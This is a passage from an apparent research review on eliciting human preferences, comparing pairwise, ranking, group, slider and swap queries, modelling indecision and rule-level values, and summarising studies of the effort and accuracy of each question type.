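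The explanation determines what the developer should do next. If the answers are noisy, averaging more of them will help. If people have stable differences, the chatbot could adapt to each user. If people can't choose, the question may need rewriting. In simulations where the forced answers looked the same in all three cases, a program given only those answers did little better than chance at picking the right response. With repetitions alone, it could recognise stable differences but confused noise with indecision. With the button alone, it recognised indecision but confused noise with stable differences.

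Real answers are harder to interpret. A person who remembers their first answer will appear to have a stable preference. If undecided people tend to pick the first reply instead of choosing either with equal probability, forced choices don't measure μ correctly. A single extra button also records ties, refusals and incomparable options as the same answer, so separating them takes more than one extra answer option.

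Forced pairs are enough for a developer who only wants to know which reply more people prefer, as long as people without a preference are equally likely to choose either reply. Their choices cancel out, so the direction of the preference doesn't change, but the margin looks smaller than it is among people who have a preference. The developer can also limit the extra answer types to a small sample and estimate μ from the ordinary data.

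### Values about a whole rule

Even one person with clear values can be unable to express them by comparing options in individual cases. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study programs that learn a rule for making many decisions, such as who should receive donated kidneys. The program asks about one case at a time, for example whether this kidney should go to patient A or patient B. But some values concern how the decisions fit together. Flanigan and Si discuss three:

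- egalitarianism: nobody should receive too little in the long run
- proportionality: each group should receive a certain share of the benefits
- equal treatment: two cases that differ only in something like a person's ethnicity should have the same outcome

In this model, a person has several priorities and ranks complete rules separately under each one. The priorities have weights that add up to 1. To answer a question about one case, the person considers how the rule might handle all the other cases and combines the results into one judgement for each priority.

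Suppose a rule allocates two identical goods, each to either Ana or Ben, and an egalitarian wants each of them to get one. The egalitarian would give the first good to whoever doesn't get the second. Asked about the first good without knowing who gets the second, the egalitarian has no more reason to choose Ana than Ben.

Now suppose the person answering is related to Ana and gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. Equality has no effect on either answer, so both answers favour Ana, and the program learns to give her both goods. By the person's weights, giving Ana both goods has a utility of 0.10, while sharing them has a utility of 0.95.

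Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly inseparable if the reasons on both sides are always equally strong and equally common, as they are here. They prove that the answers contain no evidence of such a priority. The data would look the same if its weight were 0, 0.5 or 0.99, so even a better learning method can't recover the weight from these questions.

If the reasons don't quite cancel, the answers can be misleading. Suppose the person wants Ana to get 55% of the goods and Ben 45%, and measures a rule's failure by the sum of the squared differences from those shares. If Ben gets the second good, giving the first to Ana rather than Ben lowers this sum by 0.6. If Ana gets the second good, giving the first to Ben rather than Ana lowers it by 0.4. A person who averages over both possibilities will favour Ana both times. The program then gives her 100% of the goods, although the person wanted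 a nearly even split.

These results depend on how people deal with the missing information. The cancellation proof assumes that the person treats every way of handling the other cases alike. Someone who knows that Ben has been getting most of the goods would answer differently. The program could also state who gets the second good, or ask the person to compare two complete rules, such as "one each" and "both to Ana". An egalitarian could easily answer either question. The limit therefore comes from asking about cases in isolation, and pairwise comparisons of larger options can avoid it. But ten cases with two possible outcomes each allow 1,024 rules, and to compare two of them the person would have to think about all ten cases at once.

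Pairwise questions about individual cases are enough to learn values that apply to each case separately, such as saving as many people as possible or favouring relatives. Flanigan and Si prove that their model becomes an ordinary utility model, such as Bradley–Terry, if all of a person's priorities are of this kind and the person can always resolve conflicts between them. The best rule is then the one that makes the best choice in every case.

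### When one person's priorities conflict

People can't always resolve such conflicts. Flanigan and Si examined interviews from an earlier study in which 20 people each talked through three choices between kidney patients. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard, and eight did so in at least two of their three choices.

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two utilities, so it treats a painful dilemma and a trivial choice alike. Flanigan and Si add up the reasons for each option separately. A person is indifferent if both totals are small and conflicted if they are large but nearly equal. For example, totals of 0.30 and 0.28 describe a conflict and totals of 0.05 and 0.03 describe indifference, though the difference is 0.02 in both cases.

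They then simulated what happens when people in either state have to choose. The program estimated how much a person cared about each of five patient features, on the assumption that the answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers tested three ways in which an undecided person might choose, each with 40 random sets of weights. The program then selected one of five patients in each new case. The table shows how much utility was lost, with the average loss as a share of the typical gap between the best and worst patient, and the worst loss as a share of the largest possible gap.

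| How an undecided person chooses | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that favours either patient | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the patient most similar to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The error in the learned weights was 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. When undecided people answered as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the error was negligible. Forced pairwise choices are therefore good enough for a program that only has to make reasonable decisions most of the time. They are less suitable if one bad decision could be disastrous, or if someone wants to use the weights to describe what the person values.

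Letting people report indecision avoids these distortions, and in the simulations it also made learning much faster. The next table compares three programs that chose their own questions and put them to simulated people who were often undecided. Weight error is the sum of the errors in the five weights and can be at most 2.

| Program | Average loss after 25 questions | Weight error after 100 questions |
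|---|---|---|
| Learns from reports of indecision | 0.03% | 0.014 |
| Forces a choice, and people answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts | 1.2% | 0.16 |
| Discards undecided answers | 1.8% | 0.34 |

The first program's weight error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. A report of indecision is informative because it means the reasons on both sides are nearly balanced or none is strong, and only some sets of weights fit either description. Discarding these answers wastes that information and biases the remaining data. Separate buttons for conflict and indifference had almost no effect, so one "can't decide" button would probably be enough for learning the weights.

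The savings are likely to be smaller with real people. The simulated people never misjudged whether they were indifferent, which gave the program unusually precise information. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people may also press the button to avoid thinking. They add that the benefit may depend on letting the program pick its questions, because randomly chosen ones may produce fewer useful reports of indecision. Forced choices worked better when the simulated people were undecided about almost everything and answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

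To learn people's values about a whole rule, Flanigan and Si propose asking them to state their priorities in words before comparing any cases. The program would turn each statement into a formula for scoring rules, then use comparisons to estimate the weights. If the program already had a person's stated preference for a 55/45 split, it could correctly interpret two answers in favour of Ana. Flanigan and Si haven't tested this on people, and turning a sentence such as "nobody should be left out" into a formula could easily introduce errors. The program would still need another kind of question to find the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority, since case-by-case answers contain no information about it.

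## How much effort each question takes

Query complexity is the number of answers, regardless of how much work each one takes. A pairwise comparison took a few seconds with Christiano and colleagues' video clips but about seven minutes with CH-Wang and colleagues' long chatbot replies.

Researchers gauge cognitive burden in four main ways, none of them reliable alone:

- Time is easy to record, but a bored person who has stopped reading also answers quickly.
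- Eye-tracking shows how much of the information a person looked at. Someone who skips part of it may be overwhelmed, or may already have ruled an option out.
- Consistency is how well a person's answers agree with each other or predict later ones. It falls when people are tired, but also when the options are nearly equal.
- Reported difficulty comes from asking people. They may call a question hard because it confuses them or because they dislike both options.

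Eye movements reflect what people care about. In a laboratory survey at Duke University, each person made 120 choices while a device tracked their eyes. Estimates of each attribute's importance based on the choices corresponded clearly to estimates based on eye movements.

Which question type takes the least time depends on whether time is measured per answer or per finished task. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini (2016) asked 600 online workers to judge ten paintings by giving one to five stars, by assigning any positive whole number, and by comparing all 45 pairs. Each comparison was quick, but the full set took longer than either kind of rating. The workers then saw the three resulting rankings, unlabeled, and picked the one that best matched their taste. Leaving out ties, 243 picked the ranking from pairs, 107 the ranking from stars, and 98 the ranking from numbers.

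The extra time therefore produced a ranking that people liked better. Much of that time was avoidable, since a good sorting method can rank ten options with 22 comparisons. Checco and Demartini estimate that if a program chose the pairs adaptively, the comparisons would take about as long as the ratings did.

### Two holidays or five

Meißner, Oppewal and Huber (2016), in *How Many Options?*, used all four measures in one eye-tracking experiment about holiday packages. They showed 39 people two packages at a time and 38 people five at a time.

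| Result | Two packages | Five packages |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 15.0 seconds | 24.2 seconds |
| Information viewed | 92% | 69% |
| Later choices predicted correctly | 76% | 57% |
| Reported difficulty | Higher | Lower |

People found pairs harder to answer, although the first three rows seem to show that pairs are easier. They answered pairs faster, read almost everything and made more predictable choices.

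Part of the disagreement comes from how the measures treat larger sets. People with five packages skipped more, but they still viewed 69% of the information, or about three and a half packages' worth, compared with less than two for the other group. Skipping can also be sensible, since a person who wants a beach can ignore the rest of a package once they see that the hotel is inland. With only two packages, ruling one out settles the choice.

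The prediction rates aren't directly comparable either, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five. Suppose someone picks their favourite package over each of four others in 76% of pairwise comparisons. Under the Plackett–Luce model, with the same amount of noise, they would pick it from all five only 44% of the time. So a drop from 76% to 57% isn't evidence that people chose more carelessly from the larger sets.

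A likely explanation for the difficulty ratings is that a set of five usually contains at least one package a person would be happy with, and finding it feels easy even if it takes a while. A pair may offer a good hotel in the wrong place and a poor hotel in the right one, so the person has to give something up whichever they choose.

### An earlier case against pairs

Evidence from market research fits this explanation. Pinnell and Englert (1997) analysed three surveys in which people chose between products and could also answer "none". In the first two, about 300 managers of health benefits and 250 consumers each answered questions with two, three and four products. They rejected every product in 21% to 30% of pairs, depending on the order of the questions, but in only 11% or 12% of sets of four. Some difference would arise even if people chose at random, because "none" is one of three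 possible answers for a pair and one of five for a set of four. Pairs also offer less chance of finding something acceptable.

Pinnell and Englert reached a different conclusion from the holiday experiment about how carefully people consider pairs. In the third survey, one group answered 12 questions with two products each, and another answered 12 questions with seven. After two of the questions, they unexpectedly asked some people to recall the attributes of the product they had just chosen. People recalled 24% of the attributes correctly after choosing from two products and 35% after choosing from seven.

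This is surprising, since a person choosing among seven products with seven attributes each has 49 values to read, compared with only 14 for a pair. Pinnell and Englert suggest that people shown a pair compare the two products with each other, while people shown seven see most of the available range and judge each product against it. The result doesn't strictly contradict the eye-tracking data, because a person can look at a value without remembering it.

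People also seemed to simplify more when choosing between only two products. In the first survey, Pinnell and Englert compared each attribute's weight in people's choices with its weight in an earlier set of ratings. The least important of five attributes had 17% of its expected weight in pairs and 62% in sets of four. The most important attribute had more weight than expected in both, especially in pairs.

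To compare consistency, Pinnell and Englert used both kinds of answers to predict the same choices, which is a fairer test than a plain prediction rate. Utilities estimated from sets of seven correctly predicted 66% of other people's choices between two products, compared with 63% for utilities estimated from pairs, a small but statistically significant difference. For choices among seven products, the rates were 38% and 34%.

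The larger sets also gave more precise estimates. Standard errors were 25% smaller on average, as if there had been about 1.8 times as many answers. This is close to the gain expected under the Plackett–Luce model, where a choice among seven equally good options has about 1.7 times as much Fisher information as a choice between two. But the estimated utilities were also 59% larger, and under the model they should not grow with the number of options. Either people answered more consistently when they saw seven products, or they weighed the attributes differently.

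These gains take relatively little extra time, since people spend longer on a larger set but much less time per option. In the first two surveys, people took 28% to 43% longer over four products than over two. In the third, they averaged 15.6 seconds for seven products and 9.4 for two, an increase of about 65%. In the holiday experiment, they took 61% longer over five options than over two.

Habits can distort these times. Halfway through the third survey, the two groups swapped formats. Over the next four questions, people who moved from pairs to sets of seven took only 9.5 seconds per answer, barely more than the 8.8 seconds of those who moved the other way. Pinnell and Englert suspected that the first group had developed shortcuts on the pairs and carried them over, though the groups may have differed in reading speed. Psychologists call people who keep using an old search method "sticky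 adapters". Meißner, Oppewal and Huber (2020) tested this idea in *Surprising adaptivity to set size changes in multi-attribute repeated choice tasks* by tracking people's eyes over eight choices, and found people surprisingly adaptive to changes in set size. A study that gives each person several formats still needs to vary the order.

Pinnell and Englert advise against pairs, but they don't recommend asking for a fuller ranking instead. They describe earlier studies in which people also named their second choice, which added about 15% to the time. Second choices were noisier than first choices and differed from them systematically, and utilities estimated from second choices were worse at predicting first choices. These studies are evidence against the Plackett–Luce model's assumption that people choose their second favourite in the same way as their first.

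### Adding one option to a ranking

A ranking query can build on the previous one, so the person doesn't have to sort a whole new set each time. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) tested a version in which the user first ranks two options, then places one new option in the list at each step. In their pairwise version, the user compares the winner of the last comparison with a new option, so both versions introduce one new option per query. In a clustering version, the user picks the best option and sorts the others into good and bad.

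Zintgraf and colleagues asked 50 online workers to choose among job offers that differed in salary, length of probation and the number of days they could work from home. The workers answered on behalf of an imaginary person whose tastes the researchers described, and had one minute for each type of query. They answered about 15 pairwise queries, but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering queries. That is about 4 seconds to compare two jobs and 6 to 7.5 seconds to place a job in a list.

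Most workers found the effort acceptable in every version, though slightly more complained about ranking. They were most likely to feel that the program understood them when it used pairs. But when they compared the three versions as tools for making a decision, they put ranking first most often and last least often. Clustering was the least popular, which surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be the easiest.

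The researchers think people liked ranking because it gave them more control and let them see a new job beside the earlier ones. A person answering pairwise queries can't look back at the jobs they have rejected or correct a mistake. Willingness to use a tool is therefore separate from the effort it takes, and a designer who measured only response time or complaints would have picked the less popular version.

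Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then tested pairs and rankings. They had to choose among 75 ways of running traffic signals in a busy area, judged on 11 measures of delays and queues. They could stop whenever they were satisfied.

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise queries | 22 in 4 min 6 s | 20 in 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking queries | 8 in 1 min 43 s | 12 in 6 min 14 s |
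| Used first | Pairs | Ranking |
| Preferred | Ranking | Ranking |

Each expert spent longer on whichever version they used first, so the times are weak evidence about which is faster. Before being satisfied, the first expert needed just over a third as many ranking queries as pairwise ones, and the second needed 60% as many. The two experts arrived at the same plan with rankings but at different plans with pairs, though with only two people that could easily be a coincidence.

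Simulated users in the same paper found better options with rankings than with the same number of pairwise queries. The evidence for rankings was weaker with real users, who answer more pairwise queries than rankings in the same time. In the job study, all three versions led to similarly good offers, possibly because the speed of pairwise answers made up for the smaller amount of information in each.

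### Slower answers that felt easier

In another study, people did not rate the answers that took longer as more demanding. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents Active-MoSH, a system in which the user moves sliders to set a minimum and a target for each attribute instead of comparing options. The full version also shows options just outside the user's limits, in case the user has overlooked something good.

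The researchers recruited 21 online workers to choose an AI-generated portrait for a magazine cover. Each magazine wanted a particular balance of realism and vivid colour, and the workers used four formats to look for a suitable image. Afterwards they rated each format from 1 to 5.

| Format | Seconds per answer | Mental effort | Expressiveness | Trust in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 2.8 | 2.75 | 3.20 | 3.83 |
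| Rank all images | 11.5 | 2.25 | 2.58 | 3.50 |
| Rank the top three | 16.7 | 3.00 | 3.58 | 4.00 |
| Set minimums and targets | 9.7 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.50 |

Ranking all the images took four times as long per answer as choosing between two, but the workers rated it as less effort. They were rating the whole experience rather than a single answer, and many quick decisions may be more tiring than a few slow ones. The difference in ratings is only weak evidence, though, because the researchers didn't report a significance test for it and the ratings came from the workers' second sessions. The realism and colour scores also appeared under every image, which made ranking easier than it would be for options without numbers.

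Ranking only the top three images took longer than ranking all of them, even though it leaves some of the order open. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because people first had to decide which images to rank. But times varied widely, with standard deviations of 14.0 seconds for the top three and 12.3 seconds for the full ranking.

The sliders required significantly more effort than any other format. Wilde and colleagues' participants also found a slider harder to use than buttons. But the workers trusted the slider results most, and after two rounds they had found significantly better images with sliders than with pairs or full rankings. So extra effort can be worthwhile if it gets people to a good option sooner.

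These timings also show that the effort assumed in simulations can be too low. For some simulations, the researchers assumed that setting a limit takes twice as much effort as a pairwise comparison and that ranking k options takes k times as much. When measured, the sliders took about 3.5 times as long as a comparison, and the top-three ranking took about six times as long. Active-MoSH still did best in two simulated tasks when the researchers based effort on the measured times, but a method with a smaller lead might not have.

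### Comparing groups of videos

People can also judge many options at once by comparing groups. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that arranges a robot's movements in a circular chart, with similar movements close together. The user picks two groups of videos, removes any that don't belong, and says which group is better. The program turns this answer into as many pairwise preferences as there are videos in the larger group.

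Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one to train a simulated one-legged robot to hop. They had 21 minutes of answering time with each, after half an hour of training. The researchers told them to look first for movement to the right, then for height.

| Result | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences recorded | — | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that were wrong | 12.8% | 10.8% |
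| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
| Rated easier to use | Yes | No |
| Rated more efficient and useful | No | Yes |

The 86.7% refers to the pairs the program recorded, not to the number of decisions people made. A comparison between a group of five and a group of eight counts as eight preferences. The designer still gets more training data from the same working time without more errors, but one careless answer to such a comparison can produce eight wrong pairs.

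The robot learned better from groups in seven of the ten cases, but the sample was too small for the difference in reward to be statistically significant. The expert whose robot did best said that the group interface allowed more comparisons at once but was "more cognitively demanding". Most of the others liked having an overview and choosing what to compare, but one found three buttons more efficient than the extra options.

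In simulations, Kompatscher and colleagues found a larger, statistically significant advantage, with a normalised reward 69% higher for groups than for pairs. However, the simulated user chose groups by looking at the true rewards, which no person can do. When they limited both methods to the same number of recorded preferences, the advantage was no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from collecting more data, and people get it only if they can keep judging whole groups accurately.

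### Are swap queries easier?

Koriche and Zanuttini limited their algorithm's membership queries to swaps because they expected people to find them easier. They cite a review by the marketing researchers Green and Srinivasan of conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people judge products described by several attributes. The review is a reasonable source of advice on simple questions, but it is not an experiment on swap queries. Conjoint researchers simplified some surveys by describing products with only two attributes at a time. This gives people less to read, but both attributes can change, so people may still face a trade-off.

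In theory, swaps should take less effort to answer. Two flats with six attributes each have 12 values to read. If the flats differ only in the balcony, a program can show the five shared values once and the two balcony values beside them, leaving seven to read. The person also doesn't have to weigh the balcony against another attribute, which avoids the kind of unwelcome compromise that may have made pairs of holidays feel hard to compare.

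A swap can still be difficult to answer. Susan can't choose between a red and a white shirt until she looks at the jacket and trousers, so the shared attributes are part of the question. If she overlooks them, she may give the same answer for every suit, and the robot will miss the dependence the swap was meant to detect. A swap may also be hard to answer if the person likes both values equally, or if the question describes an option that makes no sense.

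The closest experimental evidence concerns attribute overlap, where two options share the values of some attributes but differ in others. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2019) tested this by randomly assigning 3,320 people to different designs of a health survey. Overlap made it significantly easier for people to see the differences between the options and to choose. It also reduced dropout by 30% and raised the consistency of their choices by 30%. Overlap combined with colour to highlight the differences reduced dropout by 40% to 50% and raised consistency by more than 60%.

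The experiment is good evidence for part of the claim because it was large and randomised, and several measures of burden improved together. But a survey that measures trade-offs has to leave at least two attributes different, while a swap leaves only one. Removing that extra difference might reduce the burden further, or most of the benefit might come from removing the first few. The colour coding results also suggest that part of the problem is spotting the differences, which a designer can make easier without changing the options.

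Merker and colleagues found that explanations made comparisons easier, but this support is more indirect because the two movements still differed in other ways. Bıyık and colleagues found that informative pairs can be easy to compare, which is even less direct support because their program didn't restrict pairs to one difference.

A swap may also be easy only because its answer is obvious, as with a choice between two rents. Pinnell and Englert describe an analysis of existing surveys in which closely matched options gave the same precision as unequal ones with 30% fewer people, and each question took only 7% longer. They also point out that overlap reduces the information in each choice, and recommend showing enough options to avoid it. A fair test of swaps would therefore have to compare them with ordinary pairs whose answers are equally hard to predict.

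In their research on CP-nets, Koriche and Zanuttini, Alanazi and colleagues, and Guerin and colleagues didn't measure how long people take to answer a swap or how often they get one wrong. Swaps are plausibly easier than other pairs, but the evidence for this comes from experiments with partly overlapping options.

Researchers could compare the effort of swaps and ordinary pairs of flats directly in a fairly simple experiment. They could give the same people both types of question in random order, record response times and difficulty ratings, and repeat some questions later to check consistency. They would need to include swaps whose answers depend on an attribute the two flats share, because a CP-net learner relies on people noticing that attribute.

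## Choosing between swap queries and richer questions

Swap queries should be easy to answer, but a program that asks only swap queries misses some of what a person could tell it. The designer can make the questions richer by letting the options differ in several attributes, showing more than two options, or asking for a ranking.

### The argument for swap queries

The argument for asking only swap queries has three premises:

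- People find swaps easier to answer than other comparisons.
- A program can work out cheaply what each answer implies.
- The answers determine everything in the program's model of the person's preferences.

The evidence that swaps are easier is indirect, because Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2019), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, tested options that shared only some of their attribute values. They found that this overlap made the survey easier and avoided learning effects in the first few questions, when people are still getting used to the task. That would help a program that can ask only ten questions and can't treat the first three as practice.

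Swap answers are easy to interpret in a CP-net. Each one fills in part of an attribute's preference table, and Boutilier and colleagues showed that a program can then quickly sort a list of options in an order consistent with the network. An ordinary comparison is harder to use because any of several attributes could explain the choice.

This advantage is smaller in a model that adds up weighted attributes, where a choice between a balcony and parking shows which has the larger weight. The calculations can still become difficult with many attributes. Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, report that several earlier programs failed on such data because they couldn't compute the region of possible weights. Their program took a few hundredths of a second with 100 attributes, so the difficulty is avoidable.

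Swap answers determine an acyclic CP-net completely, and Alanazi and colleagues showed that a program needs few of them if each attribute depends on at most one other. Swap answers don't determine weights, however. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, explain that questions about a single attribute can place its values on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, but every attribute then has its own scale. Going from the worst commuting time to the best might matter ten times as much as gaining a balcony. To convert the scales to a common unit, a program has to ask about whole options.

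The argument therefore works for Susan's robot, which can choose her clothes one garment at a time, but not for most shopping, where a better product usually costs more and the customer has to decide whether the improvement is worth the price.

### The argument for richer questions

The opposing argument also has three premises:

- Each answer carries more information.
- The answers show how the person trades one attribute against another.
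- People can handle the extra options.

The claim that richer questions provide more information is much stronger for rankings than for best-of-k choices, as Saha and Gopalan's worst-case results showed. The content of the question also matters, since a swap whose answer the program can't predict is more informative than a choice among five flats when one is obviously the best.

Richer questions reveal trade-offs, but so can an ordinary pairwise comparison, such as a choice between a balcony and a parking space. A designer who wants to learn about trade-offs should therefore let the options differ in more attributes, and can decide separately how many options to show.

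People seem able to handle about five options. In the eye-tracking study of holiday packages, they found it easier to choose from five than from two. The number of attributes may be a tighter limit. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) cites earlier work suggesting that people can meaningfully compare options with no more than five or six attributes. Comparing five flats with six attributes each means reading 30 values.

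### When larger sets save time

Asking people to choose from a larger set saves time if it replaces enough pairs to make up for the longer answer. In the holiday study, people took 15.0 seconds to choose between two packages and 24.2 seconds to choose among five. Suppose pairs need 31% more answers than choices among five to estimate utilities equally precisely. Then 131 pairs would take about 33 minutes, and the equivalent 100 choices among five would take about 40.

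Under these assumptions, the result reverses if choosing among five options takes less than 1.31 times as long as choosing between two, which means under 19.7 seconds if a pair still takes 15.0 seconds. Shortening the descriptions might not lower this ratio enough, because it would speed up both kinds of answer.

The 31% matters as much as the times. The table repeats the calculation using, in place of 31%, the Plackett–Luce model's prediction for equally good options and then a figure from Pinnell and Englert's survey, where people took 9.4 seconds to choose between two products and 15.6 seconds to choose among seven.

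| Larger set | Pairs needed to replace one choice | Time for those pairs | Time for the larger choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five options, assuming 31% more answers | 1.31 | 19.7 s | 24.2 s |
| Five equally good options | 1.6 | 24.0 s | 24.2 s |
| Seven options, Pinnell and Englert's survey | 1.8 | 16.9 s | 15.6 s |

Pairs perform better in the first comparison, the two formats are nearly equal in the second, and the larger set performs slightly better in the third. These differences are too small to determine which format to use for a new task, so a designer would do better to time both in a small trial.

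The first two rows also assume that people's answers are equally noisy in both formats, which is a strong assumption because small differences in noise have a large effect. When options are close in utility, the information in an answer grows with the square of utility's effect on the choice. If that effect were 11% stronger in sets of five, one choice would replace 1.61 pairs instead of 1.31, and pairs would lose their time advantage. If it were 11% weaker, one choice would replace only 1.04 pairs, which take 15.6 seconds to answer.

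The evidence doesn't show whether answers are more or less noisy with larger sets. People may answer more consistently, which is one reading of Pinnell and Englert's results, or less carefully, because they skip more of the information.

Asking for a second favourite may save more time than adding options. In the studies that Pinnell and Englert describe, it added about 15% to the time per answer, which would raise 24.2 seconds to 27.8. If people chose their second favourite as carefully as their first, each answer would replace about 2.5 pairwise questions, which would take 38 seconds. Asking for it would still be faster than using pairs if the second choice provided only 44% of that extra information. But collecting more answers wouldn't remove the systematic difference between first and second choices.

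Swaps have no such break-even point with trade-off questions, because no number of error-free swap answers can replace even one of them.

### Following swaps with a few trade-offs

A program can use swaps to find out which attributes depend on each other, then ask a few questions about trade-offs. Suppose flats can be on a quiet or busy street, with or without a balcony, and with or without parking. The program assumes that the preferred value of each attribute depends on at most one other attribute, and asks about seven of the 12 possible swaps.

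| Choice | The same in both flats | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balcony or no balcony | Quiet street, no parking | Balcony |
| Balcony or no balcony | Busy street, parking | No balcony |
| Balcony or no balcony | Busy street, no parking | No balcony |
| Parking or no parking | Quiet street, balcony | Parking |
| Parking or no parking | Busy street, no balcony | Parking |
| Quiet or busy street | Balcony, parking | Quiet |
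| Quiet or busy street | No balcony, no parking | Quiet |

The person wants a balcony on a quiet street but would rather not have one above traffic. Their preferred street and their preference for parking don't depend on anything else. These preferences determine which flat is better in 22 of the 28 pairs. In each of the other six, one flat has the better combination of street and balcony, but only the other has parking.

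The program now asks the person to choose between a flat on a quiet street without parking and a flat on a busy street with parking, neither of which has a balcony. The person chooses the quiet street. This answer settles four of the six pairs, the one asked about and three more that follow by transitivity. For example, a balcony would make the quiet flat better, so the person must also prefer a quiet flat with a balcony to the busy one with parking.

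Next, the program asks whether the person would rather have a flat on a quiet street with a balcony or one with parking, and the person chooses parking. Nine answers have now settled 27 of the 28 pairs. The last pair is two flats on a busy street, which the person is unlikely to rent if anything quieter is available. A tenth answer would complete the ranking. A sorting method that didn't use the attributes could need 16.

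The number of questions saved depends on the answers. If the person had chosen parking over the quiet street, that answer would have settled only one pair. Swap queries can also miss a dependence that changes the strength of a preference but not its direction. Someone might want parking everywhere but care about it twice as much on a busy street, and would still give the same seven answers. A program that gave parking a single weight would be wrong on one of the streets.

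The two trade-off questions put the weights in order but don't measure them. Braziunas and Boutilier's method can do both. It divides the attributes into groups, here street and balcony in one and parking in the other, and adds up the utility of each group. Most questions concern one group at a time, with any attributes that interact with it held fixed. A few questions about whole options then establish how much each group counts. For m groups, the program needs the utilities of at most 2m whole options.

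To measure one of these utilities, the program can ask whether the person would rather have a particular flat guaranteed or a gamble with a 50% chance of the best flat and a 50% chance of the worst. If the best flat has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0, choosing the guaranteed flat means that its utility is at least 0.5. Each later question changes the odds, and five answers narrow the utility to a range of about 0.03. Braziunas and Boutilier expect people to find a direct comparison of two flats much easier than a gamble, but the comparison shows only which flat has the higher utility.

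Their program can recommend an option without knowing the exact weights. For each option, it calculates the most utility the person could lose by taking that option instead of the best one, given the answers so far. It recommends the option with the smallest worst-case loss and can stop asking questions once that loss is small enough.

### Mixing and restricting question types

In October 2026, Goldberger and Rudi presented a program that decides at each step whether to ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating or a pairwise comparison. They simulated the task of picking the best few of 10 to 160 items, with a budget of four units per item. Ratings were right 75% of the time and used one unit each, while comparisons were right 85% of the time and used two or three. They measured how far the total utility of the selected items fell short of that of the best possible selection.

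When a comparison cost two units, using only comparisons worked about as well as mixing them with ratings. When the cost rose to three, the shortfall grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone, but by only 43% to 88% with the mixture, because the program could ask for more ratings instead. With ratings alone, the shortfall was 1.34 to 15.9 times the mixture's.

The program typically began with ratings and moved to comparisons in the second half of the budget. A simple rule that switched halfway did worse in 22 of 24 set-ups, by up to 29%, though in some the difference was small. The program also needs a good estimate of how accurate people are. When the simulated evaluators were much more accurate than the estimate, its shortfall was 41% larger with 80 items, and 74% larger with 160, than with the correct accuracy. Because the experiments were simulations, they don't show how much effort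 ratings and comparisons take from real people.

Liao and colleagues introduced FHDR in December 2025 for data with a hundred or more attributes, of which a person cares about five at most. Each question describes two options using no more than seven attributes, and the person is told to treat the options as equal on all others. The person then picks an option or says that none of the displayed attributes matter.

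With 100 attributes, FHDR starts with 15 questions, each about a different block of up to seven attributes. If three attributes matter to the person, at most three blocks remain, containing no more than 21 attributes. FHDR then splits these blocks until it has found the attributes that matter, which takes about 11 more questions on average. Some of these questions show only one attribute, so they are effectively swap queries. The person then answers ordinary comparisons about the remaining attributes.

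In simulations with 100,000 options, FHDR found the user's favourite after 29 to 42 questions, depending on how many attributes mattered. An older method took about 1,100. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because FHDR stopped once the favourite was certain, while the older method continued until it had estimated the weights almost exactly.

Liao and colleagues also tested FHDR on 30 people choosing among cars with 57 attributes. They compared it with a program that asked people to pick the attributes they cared about before comparing any cars. On average, participants rated FHDR's way of asking questions 7.1 and the other program's 6.4. Eighteen people preferred FHDR's recommendation, eight preferred the other program's, and four found them comparable.

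In a survey of the same people, more than 80% said they considered at most five attributes for each of three kinds of data, which supports FHDR's main assumption. Its other assumption, that people never make mistakes, is riskier. If someone carelessly says that none of seven attributes matter, the program removes all seven and never asks about them again.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, November 2025) presents UserAlign, which uses only pairwise queries to pick the response a user will like best from a pool generated by an AI model. In each query, the user compares the current favourite with the response that could beat it by the most, given the user's earlier choices. UserAlign treats every choice as correct, so each one rules out all the utility weights that contradict it.

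UserAlign saves many questions by assuming that users make no mistakes when they compare answers. In a simulated test with 20 answers to each question about food, it took 19 comparisons on average, and the simulated users preferred its selection to the AI model's default answer 99% of the time. A version that allowed for mistakes had not finished when it reached the limit of 199 comparisons, and the users preferred its selection 85% of the time.

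Comparing the current winner with each new option in turn finds the best of 20 options in 19 comparisons, even with no prior information about them, provided the answers are error-free. UserAlign's strictest stopping rule therefore saved no comparisons with a pool of 20, but a looser rule needed about 11 and did just as well. The advantage is much clearer with a pool of 1,000, where UserAlign's selection won 97% of the time after 20 comparisons and the simple method would have needed 999.

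The researchers also recruited 960 people online and compared UserAlign with a program that picked pairs at random. The table shows how often people who followed their own tastes preferred the selected response to the default. The standard errors are between 3 and 4 percentage points.

| Task | UserAlign | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Food, after 10 comparisons | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images, after 20 comparisons | 82.4% | 79.2% |

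The difference for images could easily be due to chance. When people instead played a character described to them, UserAlign's lead was 11 points for food and 8.5 for images.

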